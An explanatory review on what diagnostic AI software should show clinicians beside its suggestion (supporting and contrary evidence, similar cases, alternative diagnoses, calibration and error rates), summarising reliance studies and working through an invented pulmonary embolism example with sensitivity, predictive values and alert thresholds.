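# What to show clinicians alongside an AI diagnosis: evidence for and against, similar cases, alternative diagnoses and error rates

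## How an automated diagnosis reaches the clinician

Diagnostic software takes data about a patient, such as symptoms, blood results or a scan, and suggests which disease the patient may have. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) defines diagnostic AI as any software that automates or partly automates the diagnosis of a medical condition, whether it assists a clinician or replaces one, but excludes programs that follow fixed, predetermined rules. When the software assists a clinician, the clinician still has to decide what to do with the suggestion. To help with that decision, the screen can also show findings for and against the diagnosis, similar past patients, other diagnoses that would fit, and how often the system errs. Clinicians have their own views on which of these they want, but what matters for the patient is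 whether the material helps the clinician notice their own mistake when the system is right and reject the suggestion when it is wrong.

The patient, system and figures in the following example are invented to make the kinds of information easier to compare. An adult arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, and the system flags a possible pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries. In this example, one in ten such patients has an embolism, and the system flags anyone whose estimated probability of having one exceeds 10%.

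### Flags, scores, lists and free text

A yes/no flag is usually based on a score. The software estimates the probability of embolism and shows an alert only when the estimate is above 10%. Clinicians therefore see the same alert for a patient at 11% as for one at 70%, and no alert for a patient at 9%, although 9% and 11% hardly differ.

The invented threshold equals the share of breathless patients who have an embolism. So if the system's estimates are right on average, the flag means only that this patient's risk is higher than the average breathless patient's. Someone just over the threshold still has roughly a 90% chance of having no clot. This threshold can be sensible, since a missed embolism can kill and a false alarm usually leads to a blood test or a scan. Raising it would reduce false alarms but miss more clots, a trade-off measured by sensitivity and specificity. But a clinician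 who sees the word "embolism" in a red box, with no number, could easily think a clot is much more likely than the system estimated.

The same system could show the score itself. It could also show a ranked list, with embolism above pneumonia and heart failure, but a ranking alone doesn't show how far ahead the top entry is. A language model would more likely return a paragraph that names embolism, gives reasons and perhaps cites a guideline. If the paragraph doesn't include a probability, the clinician has to judge the degree of certainty from the wording.

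In the United States, the form of the output affects how the law treats the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials, accepts a list of diagnostic options, ranked or not, as support for a professional's own judgement. An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis counts as a specific, time-critical output, which makes the software a medical device. An embolism flag would presumably be treated the same way. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, earlier guidance, since replaced, was cautious about single answers because users are more likely to accept a lone output as correct without weighing the other information available. Under the more relaxed current policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device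 requirements on software that offers one diagnosis where the alternatives are highly improbable, if the software meets the other criteria.

### Content, method and display

Discussions of "explainable AI" often fail to distinguish between the content of what appears beside the suggestion, the method that produced it and its display. The content is the information itself, for instance that a low oxygen level raised the estimate. The method is the algorithm that extracted this information. The display is the layout, which might be a bar chart, a sentence or a highlighted row in the table of results. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) similarly separates content from presentation, and treats what triggers an explanation to appear as a separate matter.

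An experiment from outside medicine shows how content, method and display differ. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. The content was how strongly, and in which direction, each word had influenced the classifier's verdict. The method was LIME, which estimates a word's influence by removing words and recording how the output changes. The display was the review text with words highlighted in three strengths.

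The division is just as useful with a language model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages for its answers. Its method is a search loop in which one model searches a library of guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the passages it has found are sufficient, and searches again if they aren't, for up to three rounds in total. The ten best passages go to a second model, which answers the question and lists the passages it used. Those passages are the content. For the display, the researchers highlighted the sentences relevant to the question and hid the name of the guideline or textbook, so that physicians would judge the text and not its source's reputation.

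When an explanation fails to help, the fault may lie in its content, the method that produced it or the way it is displayed. The search may have found a passage about the right disease that doesn't settle the question, or it may have found the decisive passage but the layout made it hard to notice. An experiment with one heat map tests a particular content, method and display together, so its result may not hold for other heat maps.

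An explanation of why the model produced its output can also be mistaken for an explanation of why the patient has the disease. Suppose a doctor orders a D-dimer, a blood test for clot breakdown, and the embolism system raises its estimate before any result is back. "The order raised the estimate" would describe the model accurately, but the clinician would learn only that a colleague already suspected a clot, and nothing about the patient's lungs. Conversely, a language model can give sound textbook reasons for diagnosing embolism that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

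The FDA's recommendations separate information about the model from information about the patient. Faruq and Deoras list them with one item for a plain-language description of the algorithm, its data and its validation, and another for patient-specific information, including what is unknown. A clinician deciding whether to order a scan mostly needs the information about the patient. Information about the model has the narrower use of helping the clinician spot when the output was based on something irrelevant.

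### Two rates of reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right; *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the terms in the same way. Measuring them is harder than it sounds. The obvious approach is to count how often people end up agreeing with correct and with incorrect advice, but Schemmer and colleagues point out that someone who agrees with correct advice may have known the answer anyway. Their remedy comes from older research on human advisers. Each person answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. Only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness go into the measurement, which yields two rates:

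- The correction rate: among cases where the clinician was first wrong and the system right, the share that the clinician corrected. (Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance.)
- The holding rate: among cases where the clinician was first right and the system wrong, the share in which the clinician held to the right answer. (Their term is relative self-reliance.)

When the clinician first puts the breathlessness down to pneumonia and the system flags a clot, the clinician may be wrong or right. If the patient does have a clot, the flag is a chance to correct the diagnosis. If it is pneumonia, the clinician has to hold to that diagnosis despite the flag. A clinician who always obeys the system has a correction rate of 100% and a holding rate of zero, and one who always ignores it has the reverse, so neither rate means much alone. Other measures in use don't separate the two cases,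 because they record how much people change their answers but not whether they should have. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards it on a continuous scale.

Average accuracy is the most common measure, but it can almost completely hide a poor holding rate. Chanda and colleagues gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each, on diagnosis, treatment and related matters. The physicians answered alone, read CORA's answer and its citations, rated whether each citation supported that answer, and could then revise their own. The table sorts the 736 decisions. The figures in the two rows where physician and system were both right or both wrong were calculated by subtraction from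 the published counts.

| Physician's first answer | System's answer | Decisions | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 0 | 110 (correction rate 64.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 48 | 31 (holding rate 64.6%) |
| Right | Right | 473 | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All decisions | | 736 | 521 (70.8%) | 608 (82.6%) |

Accuracy rose by almost twelve points, even though physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA wrongly contradicted them. CORA was right seven times in eight, so physicians had many more chances to gain from its advice than to be misled by it. If they had switched to CORA's wrong answer in all 48 cases, a holding rate of zero, final accuracy would still have been 78.4%, well above where they started, and a hospital that looked only at the average would have considered the result a success.

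Physicians were also much more likely to keep their own right answer when CORA's evidence looked unconvincing. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) where they judged that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) where they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations, so physicians who were already half persuaded may have rated them more favorably. There was also no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from a second look at the question. Still, the drop is large enough to take seriously, and it involves citations, which designers add in the hope of making clinicians more careful.

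In the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues arranged for half of the advice to be wrong. People who saw the advice without highlighting corrected 30% of their errors and kept 72% of their right answers, and their accuracy fell slightly. With highlighting, they corrected 39% of their errors (a statistically borderline increase) and kept about the same share of their right answers, 69%. So explanations can reduce under-reliance without measurably affecting over-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

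Neither rate includes the 44 decisions in which physician and system were both wrong. No physician went on to reach the right answer in any of those, and it is hard to see how one could have unless something on the screen had suggested that both answers were wrong.

### Anchoring, premature closure and prudence

Doctors were prone to anchoring long before they had diagnostic software. Anchoring means fixing on a salient piece of information early and adjusting too little when later findings suggest a different diagnosis. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, the anchor can be a triage label, a preliminary test result or another clinician's first impression. A software flag arrives at about the same point and could plausibly have the same effect.

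Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before verifying it and then no longer looking for other explanations. It differs from anchoring, which concerns how much weight early information keeps. The two often occur together, and a primer from PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US federal health agency, treats them as one bias.

The best evidence on anchoring in breathless patients comes from *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), which examined records of 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals by people with known heart failure who came in short of breath. In about 4% of visits, the triage nurse's note gave heart failure as part of the reason for the visit. After adjustment for differences between the patients, physicians tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of visits with this label and 13.4% of those without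 it. When they did test labelled patients, they took about 15 minutes longer to do so. Yet embolism was diagnosed within 30 days about equally often in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%), so the label seems to have delayed the diagnosis even though it did not indicate who had a clot. The label was not assigned at random, however, and the study could not rule out that patients themselves steered physicians towards heart failure. For the invented patient, the flag names embolism, so the risk is that it draws attention away from a different cause.

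*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes a case with both faults. A 44-year-old man with headache and trouble finding words had masses in his brain, and a biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis and gave him steroids and a second drug, and he felt better. Over the following months, his notes stopped calling the diagnosis provisional, while repeated scans showed the masses growing. Four months after he first came in, a second biopsy found an aggressive brain cancer. His improvement had seemed to confirm vasculitis, but steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours, so it was only weak evidence for vasculitis over cancer.

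The missing habit was prudence, which means testing a suggested diagnosis against contrary findings and alternatives before acting on it, while considering both false alarms and missed disease. Newman-Toker recommends a similar practice, the "diagnostic time out", in which the clinician pauses to ask why this can't be something else, though he presents it as promising but unproven. Prudence is different from distrust. A clinician who dismissed every embolism flag would never be misled by a false one, but would also lose every correction the system could have supplied.

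The same applies when no prompt appears. Faruq and Deoras define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, and they include errors of omission, where someone fails to act because there was no prompt. Before treating the invented patient for a clot, a prudent clinician would ask what else could cause sudden breathlessness and which findings would not fit a clot. If the estimate had been 9% and no prompt had appeared, the same clinician would still have considered embolism as a possible diagnosis.

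## Which information clinicians ask for

Clinicians need information to test a suggested diagnosis against, and an obvious way to choose it is to ask them what they want to see. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) did this in unusual detail in *Human-centered XAI* (XAI means explainable AI). They searched the medical literature for the information that explanations of a diagnosis usually contain, listed 20 elements in eight categories, and asked six Dutch paediatricians how important each one was.

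| Category | Elements |
|---|---|
| General | The patient information used to make the diagnosis; why that information points to this diagnosis; a description of the condition; its prevalence |
| Evidence | Information that supports the diagnosis; information that contradicts it |
| Contrastive | Other conceivable diagnoses; why it is this diagnosis and not another |
| Counterfactual | The likely diagnosis if a particular finding had been different; the value of a finding at which the diagnosis would change |
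| Case-based | Similar cases with the same diagnosis; how this case relates to a similar one; a typical case; how this case relates to the typical one; dissimilar cases with the same diagnosis |
| Certainty | How certain the diagnosis is; what information would make it more certain |
| Input data | How the system established that a finding was present or absent; which information matters for this type of diagnosis |
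| System performance | How well the system performs on similar cases |

For the hypothetical breathless patient, a contrastive explanation would give the reasons for ranking embolism above pneumonia. A counterfactual explanation would describe what would have to be different about the patient for the system to reach another diagnosis. For example, it would have ranked pneumonia first if the patient's oxygen level had been normal.

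### Six paediatricians and one fictitious girl

The paediatricians worked at different health centres in one region and had 18.6 years of experience on average. They knew a little about AI and were not at all familiar with diagnostic support software. The researchers gave them the file of Miriam, a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It held notes of a conversation with Miriam and her mother, a questionnaire on emotional and behavioural problems from the mother, and a questionnaire on ADHD symptoms from both the mother and the teacher. An experienced paediatrician had helped write the case, which pointed to ADHD but left some room for discussion. Doctors in this role judge what is likely and can refer the child to a specialist, but they don't make the final diagnosis.

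All six paediatricians diagnosed ADHD, then imagined seven situations. In five, they explained their diagnosis to an impartial colleague, a colleague who agreed, a colleague who saw no abnormality, a mother who agreed or a mother who disagreed. In the other two, a system offered a diagnosis without reasons, ADHD in one and no abnormality in the other. For each situation, the paediatricians rated the importance of each element from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). For the two system situations, the researchers turned each element into a question, such as how certain the system was, and the paediatricians rated how important it was to be able to ask it.

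Seven elements were rated only 4 or 5, mostly 5, whether or not the system agreed with the paediatrician. These were the information the system used, the evidence for its diagnosis, the evidence against it, other possible diagnoses, the system's certainty, what would increase that certainty, and its performance on similar cases.

The description of the condition, its prevalence and the typical case were among the lowest-rated elements. None of the paediatricians rated prevalence above 3 when the system disagreed with them. The low rating makes sense, since paediatricians presumably know how common ADHD is. But the share of flagged patients who have a disease depends on its prevalence, and a clinician in an unfamiliar setting could need the figure without thinking to ask for it.

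Two paediatricians also said that if a colleague saw no abnormality, they would stress what could happen to Miriam if she went undiagnosed. The harm from a missed case also justifies an alert threshold as low as the invented 10%, but none of the 20 elements on the list covers it.

### Counter-evidence wanted but not always offered

The six paediatricians wanted more information from the system than they thought important to give other people. When explaining their own diagnosis, they all considered it important to mention the information they had used and, except to a disagreeing colleague, the evidence in its favour. They all wanted the system to give the evidence against its diagnosis and the information that would make it more certain, but there was no situation in which all six thought it important to mention either when explaining their own.

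Schoonderwoerd and colleagues interpret this as a wish to be critical. In a group interview afterwards, the paediatricians valued being able to compare evidence for and against several diagnoses. But the reason may be simpler: a doctor who explains a diagnosis has already weighed the contrary findings and only has to justify the result, while a doctor who receives one still has to weigh them. If so, the paediatricians would want counter-evidence from a colleague just as much as from a system. The researchers never asked what the paediatricians would want to hear from a colleague, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

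Developers who copy how doctors explain diagnoses to each other risk leaving out information that doctors want. A language model trained on doctors' letters may well omit it too.

The researchers also asked whether these wishes would change after some time with a system whose advice had mostly proved correct. All six paediatricians thought so, because they would learn how the system reached its decisions and need less explanation. They expected the information used and the diagnoses in similar cases to matter less, but supporting evidence, counter-evidence and certainty to remain important. This is encouraging, because people easily stop checking a system that is usually right. However, the paediatricians had never worked with such a system and were only predicting what they would want.

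### Twelve designs on paper

For a second study, the researchers condensed the 20 elements into twelve screen designs, filled them in for Miriam's case and showed them to the same six paediatricians in a booklet. The paediatricians rated whether each design was important, was understandable, showed how the system worked and how accurate it was, helped them judge when to trust the system, and would improve their decisions.

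The paediatricians liked nearly all the designs. The one that showed the system's past hits and errors did best on importance and on conveying accuracy, although one paediatrician couldn't understand it. Another couldn't understand the design for exploring how a different finding would change the diagnosis. All the paediatricians agreed that the designs showing evidence for and against, alternative diagnoses and comparisons with other cases helped them understand the system. The design that described the condition and its prevalence did worst on trust and on improving decisions.

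The request for certainty was also harder to meet than it sounds. The researchers first showed the probability that the diagnosis was correct, but found that people could misread it. They might take 50% for a random guess, or assume that below 50% another diagnosis must be more likely, which doesn't follow when there are several candidates. So the researchers replaced the number with a five-step scale in words. This avoids those misreadings but loses detail. A doctor might act quite differently on an embolism risk of 11% than on one of 30%, but both could be labelled "not sure".

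The paper contradicts itself on which design would most improve decisions. In its results section, only the comparison with other cases, where users can adjust what counts as similar, got a rating of 4 from everyone. Its discussion section attributes the unanimous approval to the comparison with a typical case. The results section is probably right, since it reports the ratings directly and nobody in the first study rated the typical case above 3 when the system agreed with them.

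The ratings support little more than a shortlist. They come from six people and one case, and the researchers did no statistical tests, which would have meant little with so few participants. In the system situations, 80% of the median ratings were above 3, and every element got a 5 from at least one paediatrician. So the seven unanimous elements stand out less than they seem to, especially as a single 3 from one person could keep an element off the list. The paediatricians also differed in what they valued. For the counterfactual elements, when explaining to others, one paediatrician's median rating was 4 and another's was 2. Most importantly, neither study measured whether any of this information made diagnoses more accurate.

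### What other clinicians ask for

Clinicians interviewed in other specialties wanted rather different information. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch hospital clinicians, mostly in internal medicine, oncology and gastroenterology, and eight AI experts. A central concern was the patients used to train the model. Clinicians wanted to know where these patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out, so that they could judge whether their own patient belonged to the group. If the invented embolism system had been trained on data that excluded pregnant women, its estimate for a pregnant patient would deserve much less weight.

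None of the 20 items on the paediatricians' list covers the training population, yet when asked at the end of the second study, all six participants said nothing was missing. The method probably explains this more than the paediatricians' views do, because people who rate a ready-made list tend not to think beyond it. Similarly, Mingels and colleagues' participants cared about representative data from the start, but their concern became more concrete once they saw a sample report with a section on class imbalance, which means that some groups or outcomes are much rarer than others in the training data.

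Clinicians also wanted performance figures they could relate to a decision. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. One clinician pointed out that even with an AUC of 0.88, the balance between sensitivity and specificity may be wrong for the question at hand. The AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but the errors a clinician faces depend on the threshold in use. Some clinicians wanted to know how many patients the model was trained on, as a sign of its quality. This is a weaker guide, because a large dataset doesn't help if it contains the wrong patients.

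The third wish was for clear limits of use. Mingels and colleagues give the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of recurrence after curative treatment for breast cancer. Others had used it to choose initial treatment, which it was not designed for, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. Some AI experts proposed that the software block predictions outside its scope, or at least show a warning. Clinicians were divided. Some expected colleagues to click warnings away, and one objected to a strict age limit because some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests.

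This sample was also small, and probably more interested in AI than the average clinician. The researchers invited 26 clinicians and 8 took part, many of whom said they were intrigued by AI.

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used AI on chest X-rays daily for four years, along with 10 AI experts. The radiologists considered it essential to see a heat map, which colours the regions the system flags as suspicious, and a confidence level for each finding. They also asked for the system's sensitivity, specificity and known weaknesses, and some wanted a reason for each finding as well as its location. One warned that a system without access to the patient's history could wrongly label a shadow as tuberculosis. Many preferred to read the X-ray themselves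 before switching on the heat map.

These answers, too, partly reflect the questions. Heat maps, confidence and ways to report errors probably featured heavily because the interviewers asked about them specifically. Counter-evidence, which all six paediatricians wanted, barely appears in the reported answers. Radiologists may find it in the image themselves, or perhaps no one brought it up.

In intensive care, accuracy mattered more to clinicians than explanation. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Each alert came with the three factors that contributed most to the prediction, as calculated by two different methods. For one patient, the first method ranked first the vital sign that had set off the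 alarm, while the second method left it out. For another patient, both methods listed the vital sign behind the alarm but ranked it differently.

These contradictions did not bother the clinicians. One doctor said that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, then work out what was wrong with the patient. This is sensible when clinicians respond to an alert by examining the patient. But the clinicians in this study saw only correct alerts. When an alert is wrong, an implausible explanation may be the only sign of the error on the screen, and clinicians who have learned to ignore odd explanations would miss it.

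Like the paediatricians, these clinicians expected to need explanations less as they gained experience with the tool, and they thought junior staff would need them more than senior staff. The Thai radiologists, who did have years of experience, had learned which findings their system often got wrong and now rechecked those more carefully. For them, knowing the system's typical errors had partly replaced explanations, which is a good reason to tell new users about these errors from the start.

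### Agreement and disagreement

Kuo and colleagues combined the findings of 44 interview and focus-group studies and report that people consider explanation crucial, particularly when a system's result differs from the clinician's judgement. Yet the paediatricians wanted the same seven elements whether or not the system agreed with them. These findings seem to conflict, probably because the studies measured different things.

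The seven elements already had a median rating of 5, the top of the scale, when the system agreed with the paediatricians, so the medians could not have risen even if the paediatricians wanted these elements more when it disagreed. Ratings lower on the scale did change somewhat. No paediatrician rated the typical case above 3 when the system agreed, but at least one did when it disagreed.

The paediatricians rated how important it was to be able to ask a question, which is different from how often they would ask it. A clinician may want an explanation to be available for every patient but open it only when surprised. The other interviews suggest this. Rahman and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians would look at explanations mainly when the output differs from what they expect or tells them something new. One of the Thai radiologists said that if the system marks the area she was already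 worried about, she is done, and if it marks another, she investigates.

The ratings also cover only one kind of disagreement, in which the system detected nothing wrong but the doctors thought the patient had ADHD. Doctors who face a possible false alarm, such as an embolism flag on a patient who seems to have pneumonia, might want different information.

So the synthesis is probably right about when clinicians look at the material, and the paediatricians' ratings show that they want it available in any case. Looking only after a disagreement saves time, but clinicians then have no prompt to look more closely when they and the system make the same mistake. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, no physician who started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it when the system was wrong too.

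Many clinicians also judge a system by whether it agrees with them. Kuo and colleagues found that for many, a system's credibility depended on how well its results matched clinicians' opinions. Of the 14 intensive-care clinicians, 12 linked trust to a match with their own thinking. A system that keeps confirming clinicians' existing beliefs will seem trustworthy but correct very few errors.

### Requested, used and useful

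Clinicians may not use the information they request, and using it may not improve their decisions. In most of the studies that Kuo and colleagues collected, researchers asked about hypothetical systems, so the results mainly show what clinicians request. In a few, researchers observed clinicians who had real systems. Lebovitz and colleagues spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists in three departments, which had AI tools for breast cancer, lung nodules and bone age. All the tools were highly accurate, but only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer engaged with theirs. Others found it tedious to check results they ended up dismissing. Explanations seemed necessary but not sufficient for radiologists to engage with a tool.

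Jussupow and colleagues, also in that collection, found that radiologists at a single German hospital differed widely in how they treated an AI system for diagnosing stroke. Some evaluated its results whether they confirmed or contradicted their own reading. Others relied on it more when it confirmed what they had found, and a third group saw no benefit in it. The same information can therefore help some radiologists check their reading carefully but only reassure others.

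Think-aloud studies show more directly how clinicians use individual pieces of information, because participants voice their reasoning as they decide. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians talk through complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and also interviewed six intensive-care teams at work. They treat a screen as a collection of "reasoning cues", pieces of information that can each affect the decision. The eight kinds of cue they tested included unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. The cues influenced reasoning in different ways. For example, some led physicians to consider alternatives, and others helped them resolve a contradiction or settle on a plan.

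Physicians valued a cue when it bore on the part of the decision they were working on, suited their current goals and added to what they already knew. This fits an old complaint that alerts often concern patients whom staff are already watching. It may also help explain why clinicians' ratings of a list of information are a poor guide to what they will use, since how much each item adds depends on the patient. However, the study was about treatment, where even experts are often unsure of the best course for a given patient. This makes it hard to judge whether a change in a physician's reasoning is for better or worse, and the findings may not carry over to diagnosis.

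Clinicians request and use heat maps without clear benefit. The Thai radiologists put them at the top of their list. But Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong also cite a usability test of another chest X-ray tool, in which reporting took 14 seconds (33%) longer with AI assistance, largely because radiologists were looking at the heat maps, though the difference was not statistically significant. In other evaluations they cite, the methods behind such maps gave results that were hard to reproduce and were unreliable at locating abnormalities, so the maps could mislead radiologists as well as slow them down.

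Citations raise the same doubt, because physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong one. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues warn that too much detail may increase over-reliance, even though the paediatricians in their study rated nearly every detail important.

To find out which information is useful, researchers have to measure how it affects clinicians' diagnoses. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues call for testing a working prototype under realistic or simulated conditions and measuring what clinicians do as well as what they think. To test counter-evidence, researchers would show clinicians wrong AI diagnoses, some with the contrary findings and some without, and compare how often clinicians keep their own correct answers. They would need to make the same comparison for correct AI diagnoses, because contrary findings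 could also lead clinicians to reject a correction they needed.

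## Sensitivity, specificity and the chance that this patient is ill

The clinicians in these interviews cared how accurate a system is, but no single figure fully describes accuracy. A system can catch nine in ten clots and still be wrong about most of the patients it flags. To judge a flag, a clinician needs to know how likely a flagged patient is to be ill, preferably with an estimate for the individual patient.

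### The two-by-two table

Suppose the invented embolism system has assessed 1,000 breathless patients in the emergency department, and scans have since shown that 100 of them had a clot. The system flagged 90 of those 100 patients and 135 of the 900 without a clot.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 135 (false positives) | 225 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 765 (true negatives) | 775 |
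| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with a clot whom the system flags: 90/100 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without a clot whom it does not flag: 765/900 = 85%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have a clot: 90/225 = 40%.
- The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who have no clot: 765/775 = 98.7%.
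- The likelihood ratio of a flag is sensitivity/(1 − specificity): 0.90/0.15 = 6.
- The likelihood ratio of no flag is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity: 0.10/0.85 = 0.12.

Calculating sensitivity or specificity requires knowing who is ill, which the clinician doesn't know yet. The clinician knows only that the system flagged this patient, so the relevant row is the top one, where 135 of 225 patients have no clot. Someone who mistakes a sensitivity of 90% for a 90% chance of a clot has divided by the number of patients with a clot instead of the number flagged.

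A likelihood ratio converts the chance of disease before the flag into the chance after it. It multiplies the odds, which are the number of patients with the disease for each patient without it. Before the flag, the odds of a clot are 1 to 9. A flag is six times as common among patients with a clot as among those without, so it raises the odds to 6 to 9, a chance of 6 in 15, or 40%. If no flag appears, the odds fall to 0.12 to 9, a chance of 1.3%. The system is therefore much better at showing that a clot is unlikely than at confirming one.

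### The same system where clots are rarer

If the same software were used in a general practice where 2% of breathless patients have an embolism, 20 of every 1,000 would have one. The system would flag 18 of them, along with 147 of the 980 patients without an embolism. Only 18 of the 165 flagged patients, about 11%, would have an embolism, although sensitivity and specificity are the same as before. In a clinic where 30% of patients had an embolism, 72% of flagged patients would have one.

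The calculation assumes that only prevalence differs, but sensitivity and specificity can change too. Patients in general practice may come earlier, with smaller clots that are harder to detect. Hospital patients without a clot may more often have another serious lung or heart disease that resembles one. A hospital that wants figures for its own patients may have to measure sensitivity and specificity itself.

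A developer can also report a predictive value that is correct but misleading. If half the patients in the test data had a clot, the invented system would have a positive predictive value of 86%. A clinician in the emergency department who saw that number would think a flag was more than twice as reliable as it is.

The paediatricians' low ratings for prevalence are not a problem if the screen already shows a predictive value calculated for their own clinic. With only sensitivity and specificity, they could not work out how likely a flagged patient is to be ill.

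### Where to set the threshold

The sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 85% apply only when the alert threshold is an estimated risk of 10%. Raising or lowering the threshold changes the software's error rates. The figures below, also invented, are for the same 1,000 emergency patients.

| Alert above | Flagged | Clots found | Clots missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
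|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 310 | 96 | 4 | 214 | 96% | 76% | 31% |
| 10% | 225 | 90 | 10 | 135 | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 20% | 135 | 78 | 22 | 57 | 78% | 94% | 58% |
| 50% | 75 | 58 | 42 | 17 | 58% | 98% | 77% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed clot is than a false alarm. If a missed clot is nine times as bad, the 10% threshold is best. Its 135 false alarms and 10 missed clots are together as bad as 225 false alarms (135 + 10 × 9), compared with 250 for the 5% threshold and 255 for the 20% threshold. If a missed clot is only three times as bad, the 20% threshold is best, with a total equivalent to 123 false alarms.

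In general, if a missed case does harm M, a false alarm does harm F and the estimated probability of disease is p, an alert is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. The best threshold is therefore F/(F + M), which is 10% when a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Any existing threshold also implies a judgement about the two harms. Alerting at 50% implies that the two errors are equally harmful, which few clinicians would accept for embolism.

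The harm of a false alarm depends on what the clinician does next. A false alarm that leads to a D-dimer test does little harm. If it leads straight to blood-thinning drugs, some patients will bleed for no benefit, so the threshold for treatment should be much higher than the threshold for testing. A single flag can't support both decisions, which is a good reason to show the estimate as well.

### Why 40% may be wrong for this patient

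Of the flagged patients, 40% have a clot, but an individual patient's chance of having one can be far from 40%. Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% would remove 90 patients from the flagged group, of whom 12 (13%) have a clot. Among the 75 patients with estimates above 50%, 58 (77%) have a clot.

For a patient just over the threshold, at 12%, the estimate corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, compared with 6 for the flag. A clinician who knows the predictive value but not the estimate would put this patient's risk at 40%, more than three times its true value. The same clinician would also give a figure of 40% for a patient whose true risk is 80%.

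The 40% is still the right figure for someone who knows only that the system raised a flag. Once the estimate is on the screen, the clinician should use it instead. Multiplying the estimate by the flag's likelihood ratio would count the same evidence twice, because the flag is based on the estimate.

### Confidence and calibration

The 12% is the model's estimate of the chance that this patient has a clot. Unlike an error rate, it isn't a count of past mistakes, and it may be wrong. Whether to believe it depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its estimates match actual outcomes. If the model is well calibrated, about 12% of the patients it gives a 12% chance of a clot will have one.

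To check calibration, developers group past patients by the system's estimate of their risk and count how many in each group had the disease. In the invented data, 13% of the 90 patients with estimates between 10% and 20% had a clot, so the estimates in that range look sound. If 30 of them had had a clot, the system would have been underestimating the risk for patients whom a clinician might well send home.

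A well-calibrated system can still be useless. A program that gave every patient in this emergency department a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish patients with a clot from those without. A model can also rank patients very well but give wrong percentages. If developers halved every estimate, the order of the patients would stay the same, and so would the AUC, which measures only ranking.

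A model that is well calibrated in one setting can also be badly calibrated in another. Suppose the model trained in the hospital gives a patient in the general practice a 12% chance of having a clot. If the two settings differ only in how common clots are, the patient's real chance is about 2.4%.

Poor calibration is more dangerous if clinicians trust confident systems more. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites a small study in which radiologists' trust in software that classified breast lesions came mainly from the certainty of its prediction. If that holds more widely, clinicians will find it especially hard to reject a wrong diagnosis with a high percentage beside it. The same problem arises when a language model describes an embolism as "highly likely", which is informative only if someone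 has checked how often such diagnoses are right.

### Performance on patients like this one

All six paediatricians wanted to know how the system performs on similar cases. This is sensible because a system that works well overall may work badly for some groups, such as pregnant patients. But the more closely a group resembles the patient, the fewer people it usually contains.

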